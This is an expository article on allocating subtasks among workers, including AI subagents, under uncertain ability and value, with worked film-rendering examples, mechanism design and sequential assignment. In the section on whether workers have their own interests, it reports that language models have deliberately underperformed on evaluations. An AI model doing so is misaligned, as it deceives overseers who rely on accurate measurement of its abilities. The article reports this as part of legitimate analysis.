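# Allocating Subtasks Among Workers When Ability and Value Are Uncertain

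## The allocation decision and what is unknown in it

Task allocation is the problem of deciding who does which part of a job. The *delegator* is the person, firm or program that hands out the parts and receives whatever value they produce. A *subtask* is a part that can go to one worker as a unit, and a *worker* is anyone or anything that can take it on, such as an employee, a contractor, a robot, a data centre or an AI model. If the delegator knew how good, busy and expensive each worker was, and what the finished subtask would bring in, it could calculate the best allocation. Usually it knows some of this, guesses some, and has to ask the workers for the rest, though they may have reasons not to answer honestly.

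A delegator with three workers has five options, since it can also do the subtask itself or leave it undone. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) treats leaving a subtask undone as assigning it to an imaginary worker who charges nothing and always fails. If the delegator can do the subtask itself, it is added to the list as another worker, with its own cost and chance of failing.

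### Three workers and one subtask

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A film graphics company wants a batch of images rendered, which would be worth 300 to it when finished. Three contractors could do the work, and they differ in what an attempt costs them and in their *success probability*, the chance that they complete the subtask to the required standard.

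The quantity to compare is the *expected surplus*, p × v − c, where p is the probability of success, v is the subtask's value, and c is the worker's cost of trying.

| Worker | Cost of trying (c) | Success probability (p) | p × v | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 270 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 300 | 100 |

Worker 2 should get the subtask, although worker 1 is cheaper and worker 3 never fails. Leaving the images unrendered yields zero. Ramchurn and colleagues assume that the company could not render the images itself for less than they are worth. If it could render them at a cost of 170 and never failed, its surplus would be 130 and it should keep the work.

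The formula assumes that the worker bears its cost as soon as it tries, whether or not it succeeds, that a failed attempt is worth nothing to the delegator, and that everyone cares only about averages. With worker 2, the two sides together gain 150 nine times in ten and lose 150 otherwise. A company that could not survive that loss might sensibly prefer worker 3 and a certain 100. The surplus is the total for the delegator and worker together. How they divide it depends on the payment, which is a separate problem.

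The example is useful because small changes in the estimates can change the ranking. If worker 2 really succeeds only eight times in ten, its surplus drops to 90 and worker 3 becomes the right choice. The ranking switches at a success probability of about 0.83, less than seven percentage points below the figure in the table. The value matters as much. If it is 600 instead of 300, reliability is worth more and worker 3 has the larger surplus, 400 compared with 390. If it is 150, all three surpluses are negative and the company should not assign the images to anyone.

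### Who knows what, and when

A worker's *capacity* has two parts, its ability and its free room. Ability is how likely the worker is to succeed at the subtask. Porter and colleagues assume that each worker already knows its own success probability and cost, and that nobody else does. The worker reports both, truthfully or not. The delegator then awards the subtask with a contract under which payment depends on whether the worker's attempt succeeds.

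The assumption that workers know their own ability is strong, and for AI models it is false. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models from three families to state their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that newer models also overestimate themselves, with predicted success rates 13 to 41 percentage points above the real ones on two sets of tasks done by typing commands at a terminal. Even the smallest of those errors would erase worker 2's lead. If it announced 0.9 in good faith and its true figure were 0.77, its surplus would be 81.

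Sometimes other people know a worker's ability better than the worker does. Ramchurn and colleagues imagine a cheap firm, PoorRender Ltd, that sincerely reports a high success probability because it thinks its images are good enough for a feature film. Its customer has a different standard for success, so the firm's past customers are a better source than the firm. The delegator learns about ability slowly, from results. One finished subtask is compatible with a success probability of 0.5 or 0.9, and the delegator never sees how the workers it passed over would have done.

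Free room is how much more work the worker can accept now. The worker generally knows this, but the delegator has to find out. *Two-Stagification* (2025) points out that in large computer clusters, finding out in practice requires an exchange of messages between the servers and the program that hands out jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists what the messages would have to cover for AI workers: available computing power, remaining budget, current load, and how full the model's context window is (the limited span of text it can work with at once). This information quickly becomes outdated. A delegator that relies on outdated information finds out when the worker declines the subtask, or accepts it and finishes late. If worker 2 is full, the subtask goes to worker 3 and the loss is 20.

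Cost is normally the worker's private knowledge. The delegator sees the worker's asking price but may never learn the underlying cost. Porter and colleagues separately consider the case in which the delegator can verify costs after the work is done. They can guarantee considerably more in that case, including protection for the delegator against an expected loss. The worker may also have only an estimate of its own cost. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI workers to request more resources often in the middle of a subtask, because precise budgets are hard to set in complex environments.

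Porter and colleagues and Ramchurn and colleagues both assume that the delegator knows a subtask's exact value, which is probably the most generous assumption in either paper. A subtask's value can depend on what happens to the other subtasks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) describes the same difficulty among telecom firms buying radio frequencies region by region. A firm that wants a national network cannot say what a licence for Lapland is worth until it knows whether it will also get one for Skåne, at the other end of Sweden. Similarly, the value of half a computer program becomes clear only when the whole job is complete, and sometimes not even then.

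### Mechanisms, auctions and dispatch policies

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into an assignment and, where there are payments, into payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic mechanism design* describes a mechanism as an algorithm with payments added, for participants who will follow their own interest and cannot be relied on to follow the algorithm. A mechanism is *truthful* if no worker gains by misreporting; in the strictest version, this holds whatever the other workers report. Porter and colleagues describe a rule that looks reasonable but is not truthful. The delegator asks each worker for its success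 probability, chooses the worker who reports the highest, and pays a fixed sum on success. If trying costs nothing, every worker will claim a probability of one.

An *auction* is a mechanism in which workers compete through bids. A *bid* is whatever a worker reports about the subtask before the award, such as its cost, its confidence or its plan. Bids may be open or sealed, and the price may be based on the winner's own bid or the runner-up's. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of auctions, suppliers in public procurement often submit sealed prices, and the cheapest wins if it meets the quality requirements. If the film company dropped the quality requirements and each contractor bid its true cost, Worker 1 would win at 100, and the expected surplus would be 50 instead of the available 120.

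A *dispatch policy* is a fixed or learned rule that uses the subtask and the state of the workers to choose a worker, without bids. In the computer clusters that *Two-Stagification* describes, the policy assigns each job to a server, which then schedules it. The simplest policy, round robin, assigns jobs to servers in turn, and is optimal when the dispatcher has no information except its own earlier decisions. A policy with more information sends each job to a server with fewer than a set number of jobs waiting, or to a random server if there is none. Policies for AI workers can also take ability into account. In *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), each agent's score for a kind of subtask is its estimated performance minus a penalty for limited evidence. The agent that holds the job gives a subtask to another agent only if that agent's score is more than 0.05 above its own.

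### Which one the delegator needs

The choice depends mainly on whether the workers have interests of their own and whether there is a record of past results to learn from.

A server in the delegator's own cluster gains nothing by exaggerating its free capacity, so the delegator can query it or measure the capacity directly. A contractor may win a contract by exaggerating, so its reports are worth little unless the payment rule rewards honesty. It is less settled whether AI models are more like the server or the contractor. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, but expect this to change once agents act for different people and firms. They also note that language models have deliberately underperformed on evaluations in controlled experiments. Even if a model is indifferent to winning a subtask, the company that sells access to it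 may want it to win.

A good record lets the delegator estimate success probabilities without relying on workers' claims. If the workers also have no stake in the outcome, a dispatch policy is enough, and with sufficient data the delegator can train one, even an AI model that plans and assigns the whole job. Without a record, the delegator has to ask workers how likely they are to succeed, or try them out and learn from the results. A disinterested worker has no reason to lie but can still be wrong, as the overconfident language models show. The hardest case is a self-interested worker with no history, and that is when a delegator most needs a truthful mechanism. A record also helps with self-interested workers, but they still have a stake in the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a worker can make its history look better by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

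### When the delegator is an AI system

Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex let an AI model delegate parts of a job to other AI models, usually called subagents. The delegating model has imperfect information about what it and the other workers can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for this situation. In their definition, delegation includes transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job and choosing a worker, so somebody has to specify the worker's role and its limits and settle who answers for a failure. The delegator can do the work itself, use a subagent whose capabilities are fully known, use an outside agent it has come to trust, or risk using an unfamiliar one. These options differ in the resources they require and in how confident the delegator can be in them.

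The framework describes a subtask by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the worker needs and how sensitive that background is) and subjectivity. The formula for expected surplus already includes some of these. Three of the others show what it leaves out.

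*Criticality* is how bad the consequences of failure are. The three-worker example counts a failure as worth zero, but a failed subtask can also do damage. Suppose a failed rendering cost the film company a further 200, for example in penalties for a late film. Worker 2 has a one-in-ten chance of failing, so its expected surplus would fall by 20 to 100, the same as worker 3's. If the penalty were any larger, the job should go to worker 3, who never fails.

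*Verifiability* is how easily the delegator can check the result. Tests can check code, so the delegator can use a worker it does not trust, but open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or labor-intensive oversight. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a subtask only if the delegator can check the result, and splitting subtasks until it can check each piece.

*Reversibility* is whether a subtask's effects can be undone, as they can after drafting an email but not after sending it. If a reversible subtask fails, the delegator can reassign it automatically, but if the subtask is irreversible and critical, the delegator should stop the work or bring in a human.

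Delegating a task adds the costs of choosing a worker, negotiating, writing the contract and checking the result. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that there is a threshold below which a short, safe, predictable task is not worth delegating. In the example, even the best award loses money if these costs exceed 120.

The framework is a design proposal, and current models do not reliably apply such a floor. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 166 office-style tasks, of which annotators had marked 89 as calling for subagents and 77 as not. GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents on 93.5% of the tasks marked as not calling for them, while MiniMax-M3 worked alone on 79.7% of the tasks that were marked as calling for them. The labels reflect the annotators' view of a good plan, which favours parallel work, so they do not settle which tasks were worth delegating. When one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash,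 was given the annotators' plan, it succeeded about as often as it did working alone, in somewhat fewer steps but at roughly three times the cost.

Delegating subtasks can greatly raise or lower costs. Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, with larger gains on hard tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. In *Delegent*, Lin (2026) kept a frontier model in charge and had it pass only easy work, such as running tests, to a small model on the user's own hardware. Spending on the frontier model fell by 67% on long coding tasks and by 59% on search, with no loss in performance.

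The models are worse at choosing whom to delegate to than at deciding whether to delegate. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eleven models call on one another and checked each choice against the candidates' past results on the relevant skill. The delegating model picked the strongest candidate in 7.5% to 29.5% of cases, depending on what information it could get about the others and how it could get it. They estimate, on deliberately optimistic assumptions, that perfect choices would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points.

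## Working out what a subtask is worth

The film company in the example knew that its images would be worth 300, but most delegators have to choose a worker before they know what the finished subtask will be worth. This uncertainty matters more when a small change in the value would make a different worker the right choice.

Worker 2's expected surplus is 0.9 × v − 150, which is zero when v is about 167. Worker 3's is v − 200. The two are equal, at 300, when v is 500. The company should therefore assign nobody if the images are worth less than 167, worker 2 if they are worth between 167 and 500, and worker 3 if they are worth more. It should never assign worker 1, which beats worker 2 only at values below 125, where both lose money. Worker 1 would be worth hiring at some values only if its cost fell from 100 to below 83.

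So a rough estimate is often enough. If the images might be worth anything from 200 to 450, worker 2 should get them. Near a boundary, the right choice is harder to identify, but a mistake costs little. For example, choosing worker 2 when the value is 550 costs the company only 5.

### When it pays to find out

Suppose the images will be worth either 100 or 900, with equal chance, depending on whether a distributor takes the film. The average is 500. If the company has to choose now, workers 2 and 3 each offer an expected surplus of 300. If it can wait for the distributor's answer, it will assign nobody when the value is 100 and choose worker 3 when the value is 900. Its surplus will be 0 or 700, which averages 350. Waiting therefore gains the company 50 on average, minus any cost of the delay.

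Imperfect information can be worth much less. Suppose the company can buy a forecast that is right 80% of the time. A favourable forecast raises the average value to 740, so the company chooses worker 3 and expects 540. An unfavourable forecast lowers the average to 260, but worker 2 is still worth hiring, and the company expects 84. The two results average 312, only 12 more than the company expects without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 12. If the possible values were 200 and 450, even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing, because worker 2 is the right choice at both.

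A risk-neutral delegator (one that cares only about average results) needs to know only the average value if it can learn nothing more before choosing. An even chance of 100 or 900 is then equivalent to a certain 500. The spread of values matters if the delegator can wait, investigate or test, or if it could not survive a run of bad results. If there are several options and investigating each takes time or money, the delegator also has to decide which to look at first and when to stop, which is the problem Weitzman's search rule solves.

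The chance of success must also not depend on the value. Suppose worker 2 always succeeds on images worth 100 but only eight times in ten on images worth 900, perhaps because the valuable ones are more intricate. Its average success probability is still 0.9, but its expected surplus falls from 300 to 260, and worker 3 is now clearly better.

The value of some subtasks is a matter of taste. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, and expect such work to need a human who specifies what counts as valuable, with repeated rounds of feedback. An early sketch takes little work and helps establish the value before anyone produces the finished design.

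### The value of one part of a job

Many subtasks have no price of their own, and the delegator has to work out their value from the whole job. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 if all three of its parts succeed and nothing otherwise. Two of the parts have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If failures are independent, both of these parts succeed 72% of the time, so success on the remaining part is worth 720. Replacing a worker who succeeds half the time with one who succeeds nine times in ten adds

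1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 288.

In general, better work on one part is worth the job's value, times the success probabilities of the other parts, times the improvement.

If the film company's three contractors were the candidates for the remaining part, worker 3 should get it, since the part's value of 720 is above the threshold of 500. If the other two parts had success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the value would drop to 480 and worker 2 would be slightly better. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3, the value would be 150 and the company should not assign the part at all, because the job would probably fail elsewhere even with a strong worker on this part.

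The company could also do the other parts first, and so learn whether the remaining part is worth 1,000 or nothing. It would then hire worker 3 only in the 72% of cases where the other parts succeeded. Its average surplus from this part would be 576, compared with 520 if it commits in advance, so the information it gains from this order of work is worth 56.

Values calculated in this way do not add up to the value of the job. If all three parts were certain to succeed, each would be worth 1,000, because the job fails without it. A delegator that paid 400 for each part would seem to gain 600 on each, but would actually pay 1,200 for a job worth 1,000. The calculation works for choosing a worker for one part when the rest of the plan is fixed. To decide whether to do the job, the delegator has to compare the job's total cost with its expected value.

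By contrast, when parts substitute for one another, each is worth less the more likely the others are to succeed. Suppose two workers try different approaches to the same problem, and one success is enough. If the first approach works with probability 0.9, the second matters only in the remaining tenth of cases, so its value is 100 and none of the three contractors is worth hiring for it. Raising the second approach's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 40, compared with 360 if both approaches had to work.

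### Which workers to put together

A delegator with several jobs to staff also has to decide which workers to put together. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together. A firm whose other workers are good gains the most from hiring another good one and will bid the most for that worker, so in equilibrium workers of equal skill end up together.

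An example with two jobs and four workers shows why. Each job is worth 1,000 and has two parts. Two of the workers succeed with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.5. The table gives the total expected value of the two jobs.

| Teams | Both parts must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strong with strong, weak with weak | 1,060 | 1,740 |
| Strong with weak, twice | 900 | 1,900 |

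Grouping the strong workers is better when both parts must succeed, although it leaves the other job with only a 25% chance of success. If one worker is a backup for the other, it is better to split the strong workers between the jobs. Kremer describes the same reversal for two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. The best match in that case pairs the highest skill with the lowest.

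Small differences in skill matter more in jobs with more parts. Ten workers who each succeed 99% of the time complete a ten-part job about 90% of the time, while ten who each succeed 95% of the time complete it about 60% of the time. The model assumes that a firm cannot make up for lower skill by hiring more people, such as two mediocre chefs in place of one good one, which suits some work better than other work. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent one, so the delegator need only compare prices.

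If the parts are done in sequence and the delegator can see a mistake before continuing, the stronger workers should do the later parts. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after assistants had done the canvas and most of the figure. Suppose a job has two parts, one worker succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each attempt costs 100. The chance of finishing is 45% in either order. The expected cost is 150 with the weaker worker first, because half the time the job stops before the second attempt, and 190 with the stronger worker first.

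All of this assumes that the delegator can see how skilled its workers are. In another version of the model, firms see only test scores, so they group workers by score, and some teams end up with members of unequal skill. Kremer's evidence for the theory is indirect. For example, the theory fits the fact that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, but he acknowledges that such facts may have other causes.

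### Subtasks that arrive one by one

So far the delegator has been able to consider all the subtasks together, but they often arrive in sequence, and it has to decide whether to use its best worker now or save that worker for a more valuable subtask. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972) solved a simple version of this problem in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*. There are n workers and n subtasks, and each worker can do only one. When a subtask arrives, the delegator learns its value and must immediately assign it to a worker, with no changes later. The values are independent draws from a distribution that the delegator knows. Giving a subtask of value x to a worker with success probability p yields p × x on average.

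The best policy divides the possible values into n intervals. A subtask in the lowest interval goes to the weakest worker, one in the next interval to the second weakest, and so on. After each assignment, the delegator removes that worker and calculates new intervals for the remaining workers.

The boundaries come from a recursion. Let E(i, n) be the average value of the subtask that the i-th weakest of n workers will end up with under the best policy. When n workers remain, this worker's interval runs from L = E(i − 1, n − 1) to U = E(i, n − 1). If G(x) is the probability that a subtask's value is at most x, then

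E(i, n) = L × G(L) + M + U × (1 − G(U)),

where M is the integral of x dG(x) from L to U. The three terms are the three things that can happen to worker i when the next subtask arrives. If its value is below L, a weaker worker takes it, worker i moves down one place in the ranking, and it can expect L later. If the value is between L and U, worker i gets the subtask. If it is above U, a stronger worker takes it, and worker i keeps its place and can expect U. The lowest interval has no lower end and the highest has no upper end, so the corresponding terms disappear. The calculation starts with one worker and one subtask, where E(1, 1) is simply the average value. The expected total is each worker's success probability times its E(i, n), added up over the workers.

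The workers' success probabilities do not appear in the recursion. Suppose the delegator gives the current subtask to the next stronger worker instead of worker i. It gains the difference in their success probabilities times x, but leaves worker i to do a later subtask in the stronger worker's place. Whichever of the two remains will have the same place in the ranking, and so can expect a later subtask of the same average value, U. The delegator therefore loses the same difference times U. The difference cancels, so the delegator only has to check whether x is larger than U. It needs to know how the workers rank, but not by how much they differ.

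Suppose two workers have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and each will get one of two subtasks whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first subtask goes to the stronger worker if its value is above a threshold of 0.5, the average value of the subtask still to come. In that case its value averages 0.75, and the expected total is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.925. If its value is below 0.5, it goes to the weaker worker, and the expected total is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.575. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall expected total is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for assigning the subtasks at random. A delegator who could see both values in advance would have an expected total of about 0.767.

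The film company can use the same method if it expects three batches of images, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 600, and each contractor has room for one. The first batch goes to worker 1 if it is worth less than 225, to worker 2 if it is worth between 225 and 375, and to worker 3 if it is worth more. The three costs add up to 450 whatever the order, so they do not affect the choice. The expected surplus is about 329, compared with 270 for random assignment. This form of the theorem applies only if the company must use every worker, even when that means giving worker 1 a batch worth less than the cost of doing it. If the company can leave a batch undone, it has to take costs into account again.

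The gain comes from the variation in values. If both subtasks in the two-worker case were worth exactly 0.5, either assignment would give a total of 0.70. *Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem with Arrivals* (Righter, 2011) shows, in a more general setting where new workers also arrive, that the total increases as the values of the jobs or the workers become more variable. A delegator that replaced each future value with its average would miss this gain.

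In these examples, a delegator who can't see the future does almost as well as one who can, but the gap can be larger. *Splitting Guarantees for Prophet Inequalities via Nonlinear Systems* (Brustle, Perez-Salazar and Verdugo, 2024) proves that for long sequences of subtasks, the best policy can always get about 74.5% of what a delegator with perfect foresight would get, and that no higher figure holds for every distribution. The guarantee is lowest when only one worker is useful, so that the delegator has a single chance to pick the right subtask. It rises to at least 82.9% when exactly two workers are useful and equally good, and to at least 90% when there are five.

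### When the delegator does not know what to expect

To use the theorem, the delegator must know the number of subtasks and the distribution of their values, and in practice it may know neither. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) shows how to handle an uncertain number of subtasks when the delegator knows the odds. The delegator multiplies the value of each future subtask by the chance that the sequence gets that far, then uses the original method. If the second subtask in the two-worker case has only a 60% chance of arriving, the threshold for using the stronger worker on the first drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

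The decision is harder when the distribution of values is unknown, because each subtask's value is also evidence about the value of later ones. *Learning About The Future and Dynamic Efficiency* (Gershkov and Moldovanu, 2008) gives a two-step example. In the terms used here, a delegator has one able worker and two subtasks arriving in turn. Both values come from the same range, either 0 to 1 or 1 to 2, and the delegator considers the two ranges equally likely. If the first subtask is worth 0.9, the worker should do it, since the next will be worth 0.5 on average. If it is worth 1.2, the worker should wait, since the next will be worth 1.5 on average. No single threshold works, because a higher value for the first subtask can also raise the expected value of the second.

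*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem in a Partially Observable Markov Chain* (Nakai, 1986) similarly found that when values depend on a changing hidden state, the best policy is not always a set of thresholds. If only the person who wants the subtask done knows its value, that person may also gain by misreporting it. In the example, someone with a subtask worth 1.2 would do better to report 0.9. Delaying payment until the later values are known removes this incentive.

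A delegator that doesn't know the distribution of subtask values can use the early subtasks to set its thresholds. Khatibi and Jacobson (2018), in *Generalized Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*, assume only that the subtasks arrive in random order. With four workers, their simplest method gives the first subtask to the weakest worker and the second to the next weakest, then uses the values of those two subtasks to divide the last two between the strongest workers. Mistakes made while learning therefore affect the workers who matter least. For long sequences, the method guarantees at least a quarter of the value that perfect foresight would yield. A version that gives every subtask an equal chance of going to each worker guarantees a sixth.

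These guarantees cover the worst case, and the loss from having to learn can be much smaller when values come from a short list and the sequence is long. *Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* (2017) considers a delegator that can accept only a limited number of candidates. If the delegator knows the distribution of their values, its total shortfall against perfect foresight stays below a fixed amount however long the sequence is. The paper conjectured that with an unknown distribution the shortfall would grow, but only logarithmically with the sequence's length. *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* (2026) gives a method that keeps the shortfall below a fixed amount even when the delegator has to learn the probabilities. The method forecasts using the frequency of each type of request so far, after adding one imaginary request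 of each type. A delegator with plenty of data can also train a model to estimate these future values, as in some learned dispatch policies.

### Keeping helpers near uncertain tasks

A subtask can also be worth more because of where it puts the worker. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) describes a disaster-relief team with two kinds of robot. Search robots do tasks worth 400 each, but may run into debris that only a support robot can clear. Support robots otherwise repair infrastructure, in tasks worth 100 each. If a search robot gets stuck, a support robot has to reach it before the deadline.

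Suppose a search task has an even chance of needing help, and a support robot repairing something nearby could arrive in time. Finishing the repair is worth 100, and abandoning it to rescue the search task is worth 400. Ignoring travel time, assigning the robot to the nearby repair is therefore worth 250 on average. A repair too far away to allow a rescue is worth 100, and waiting idle beside the search task is worth 200 on average. A second support robot nearby adds only the value of its own repair, since one rescuer is enough.

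Rossano and colleagues make each robot's bid equal to the change in the whole team's expected reward if it took on the task, because robots that each pursued their own reward would crowd around the same search task. To calculate a bid, a robot considers different combinations of search tasks that might fail, works out which support robot would go to each failed task, and compares the team's reward with and without the new assignment. The team accepts only the highest bid in each round, because two assignments that are each good alone may be bad together. Robots can take over tasks that others won earlier.

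The chance that a task will need help can be estimated as the work proceeds. The method compares a search robot's actual progress with its expected progress and raises the estimated chance of failure as the robot falls behind. Support robots can then move closer before anyone declares the task a failure.

The evaluation used simulations with six robots and ten tasks in 40 random layouts. The method scored between 6% and 12% higher than a planner that reacted only after a failure. It did best when problems were serious but developed slowly, which left time to reposition. In that setting it missed an average of 0.61 high-value tasks per mission, compared with 1.00 for the reactive planner, with almost no increase in missed ordinary tasks. However, every robot has to receive messages from all the others in each round. Rossano and colleagues consider this close to impractical without central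 control, and suggest that each robot could run the whole plan on its own computer if all of them have the same information.

### Signs of a misjudged value

Overestimates are easier to notice than underestimates. If the film company believes its images are worth 900 when they are worth 100, it hires worker 3 and loses 100, which shows up in its accounts. If it believes they are worth 100 when they are worth 900, it assigns nobody and misses a surplus of 700. It may never discover this second error, because there is no failed attempt to examine.

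The work a team misses can show whether its delegator is misjudging the value of tasks. In the robot simulations, one planner treated support as a separate task and sent helpers to wait at the search tasks. When problems were serious and slow to develop, it missed 0.11 ordinary tasks per mission, compared with 0.03 for the reactive planner, but it missed fewer high-value ones. When the chance of needing help was low, tying up helpers lowered the total score. A delegator is probably overvaluing the uncertain tasks if it keeps missing routine work while its helpers wait, and undervaluing them if its helpers are always busy elsewhere when an important task fails.

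When subtasks arrive in sequence, a delegator who sets the threshold too low uses up the strongest worker early, and one who sets it too high leaves that worker with whatever comes last. Moderate errors do little harm. In the two-worker case, a threshold of t gains 0.2 × t × (1 − t) over random assignment. The best threshold, 0.5, gains 0.05, and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 keep 84% of that gain. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only 36%, because the delegator nearly always holds the stronger worker back for a second subtask that is, on average, no more valuable than the first.

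## Estimating what each worker can do

A delegator normally has to estimate its workers' success probabilities. In the film company's case, the estimate of 0.9 for worker 2 matters most, because worker 3 is the better choice if the true figure is below about 0.83. The company can look at a contractor's past results, set it trial tasks, ask it how likely it is to succeed, ask others who have hired it, or judge from how it did on similar work.

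### Track records

Suppose one contractor has succeeded in all 3 of its past jobs and another in 45 out of 50. The first has the higher success rate, but three jobs are weak evidence, because a contractor that succeeds only 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding three times in a row.

The delegator can allow for this by starting from a *prior*, an estimate based on what it knows about such workers in general. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the delegator had already seen a successes and b failures. After s successes in n real attempts, the estimated success probability is

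(a + s) / (a + b + n).

If contractors of this type succeed about 70% of the time, the company might use Beta(7, 3), which counts as ten earlier attempts. The contractor with 3 successes in 3 attempts then gets 10/13, or about 0.77, and the one with 45 in 50 gets 52/60, or about 0.87, so the perfect record ranks lower. Worker 2's expected surplus would be 110 with the longer record, above worker 3's 100, but only 81 with the shorter one. The same caution applies to worker 3, since even 50 successes in 50 attempts would give it a success probability of 0.95, not 1, and a surplus of 85.

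The more workers differ from one another, the less weight the prior should get. If they are all much alike, a few results should hardly change the estimate. Once the prior counts for fewer than about 1.6 attempts, the worker with the perfect record ranks first. The company can estimate both the average and the variation from contractors it has used before.

A record is cheap to keep, but it describes the past. A contractor may have lost its best staff since then, and an AI model may have had an update. A record also depends on which jobs the worker did, as in this example:

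| | Simple scenes | Complex scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 |
| Contractor B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 |

Contractor B is better at both kinds of scene, but its overall rate is lower because most of its work was complex. The delegator therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of subtask. Each estimate then rests on fewer results, such as A's ten complex scenes, so the prior matters more. The prior must also be specific to the kind of work. A Beta(7, 3) prior would raise A's estimate for complex scenes to 0.5, which makes sense only if contractors typically succeed at 70% of complex scenes.

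### Separating ability from difficulty

Instead of sorting subtasks into kinds, the delegator can give each one a difficulty. *Item-response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a worker with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

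1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A worker whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, two units raise it to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the observed results. A worker who solves half of a hard set of tasks gets a higher ability estimate than one who solves half of an easy set. The sets must be connected through shared tasks or workers, because otherwise a low success rate could reflect either hard tasks or weak workers.

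*CWE-bench* (2026) fits the model to AI agents' results on 250 computer-security tasks. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the model ranks the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. It also places agents and tasks on a common scale. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. On 66 of the tasks, the strongest agent would probably fail more often than it succeeded.

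A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by a number called the discrimination, which can differ between tasks (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). When discrimination is high, a small difference in ability strongly affects the chance of success. A worker whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time if the discrimination is 3, but only 57% of the time if it is 0.3.

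These models usually assume that one ability covers all the tasks, which may be false even within a narrow field. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds evidence for two distinct planning abilities in language models. The models also assume that a worker's results on different tasks are independent given its ability, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this is doubtful for some AI benchmarks.

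An AI agent's ability also depends on its scaffold (the tools, prompts and control program around the model). In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's ability as the model's ability plus the scaffold's, which lets them predict how well untested combinations of model and scaffold will do. They measure the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For new combinations on a set of software repair tasks, their method scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 for predictions based on each task's average success rate.

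### Trial tasks and similar tasks

A delegator with no record of the workers' past results can set trial tasks, but small differences in ability take many trials to detect. About ten trials are usually enough to tell a success probability of 0.9 from one of 0.5, but telling 0.9 from 0.83 with reasonable confidence takes about 80. At 150 per trial, the cost of an attempt by worker 2, 80 trials cost 12,000. Choosing worker 2 over worker 3 gains 20 per job, so the delegator would recover that cost only after 600 jobs. Trials on real subtasks are cheaper because successful ones have value, though the delegator then has to decide which workers to try in order to learn about them.

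Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an AI agent on all 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. A shorter test can choose each task based on the results so far. The most informative task is one the agent has about an even chance of solving, because an almost certain success or failure adds little information. Ge and colleagues also started each test from the estimate based on the agent's model and scaffold. Before any testing, that estimate was as accurate as the result of about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate and the choice of tasks no longer made much difference.

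Trials can mislead because the worker may try harder than usual or may have seen the tasks before. The tests used for grading may also reject good work or accept bad work.

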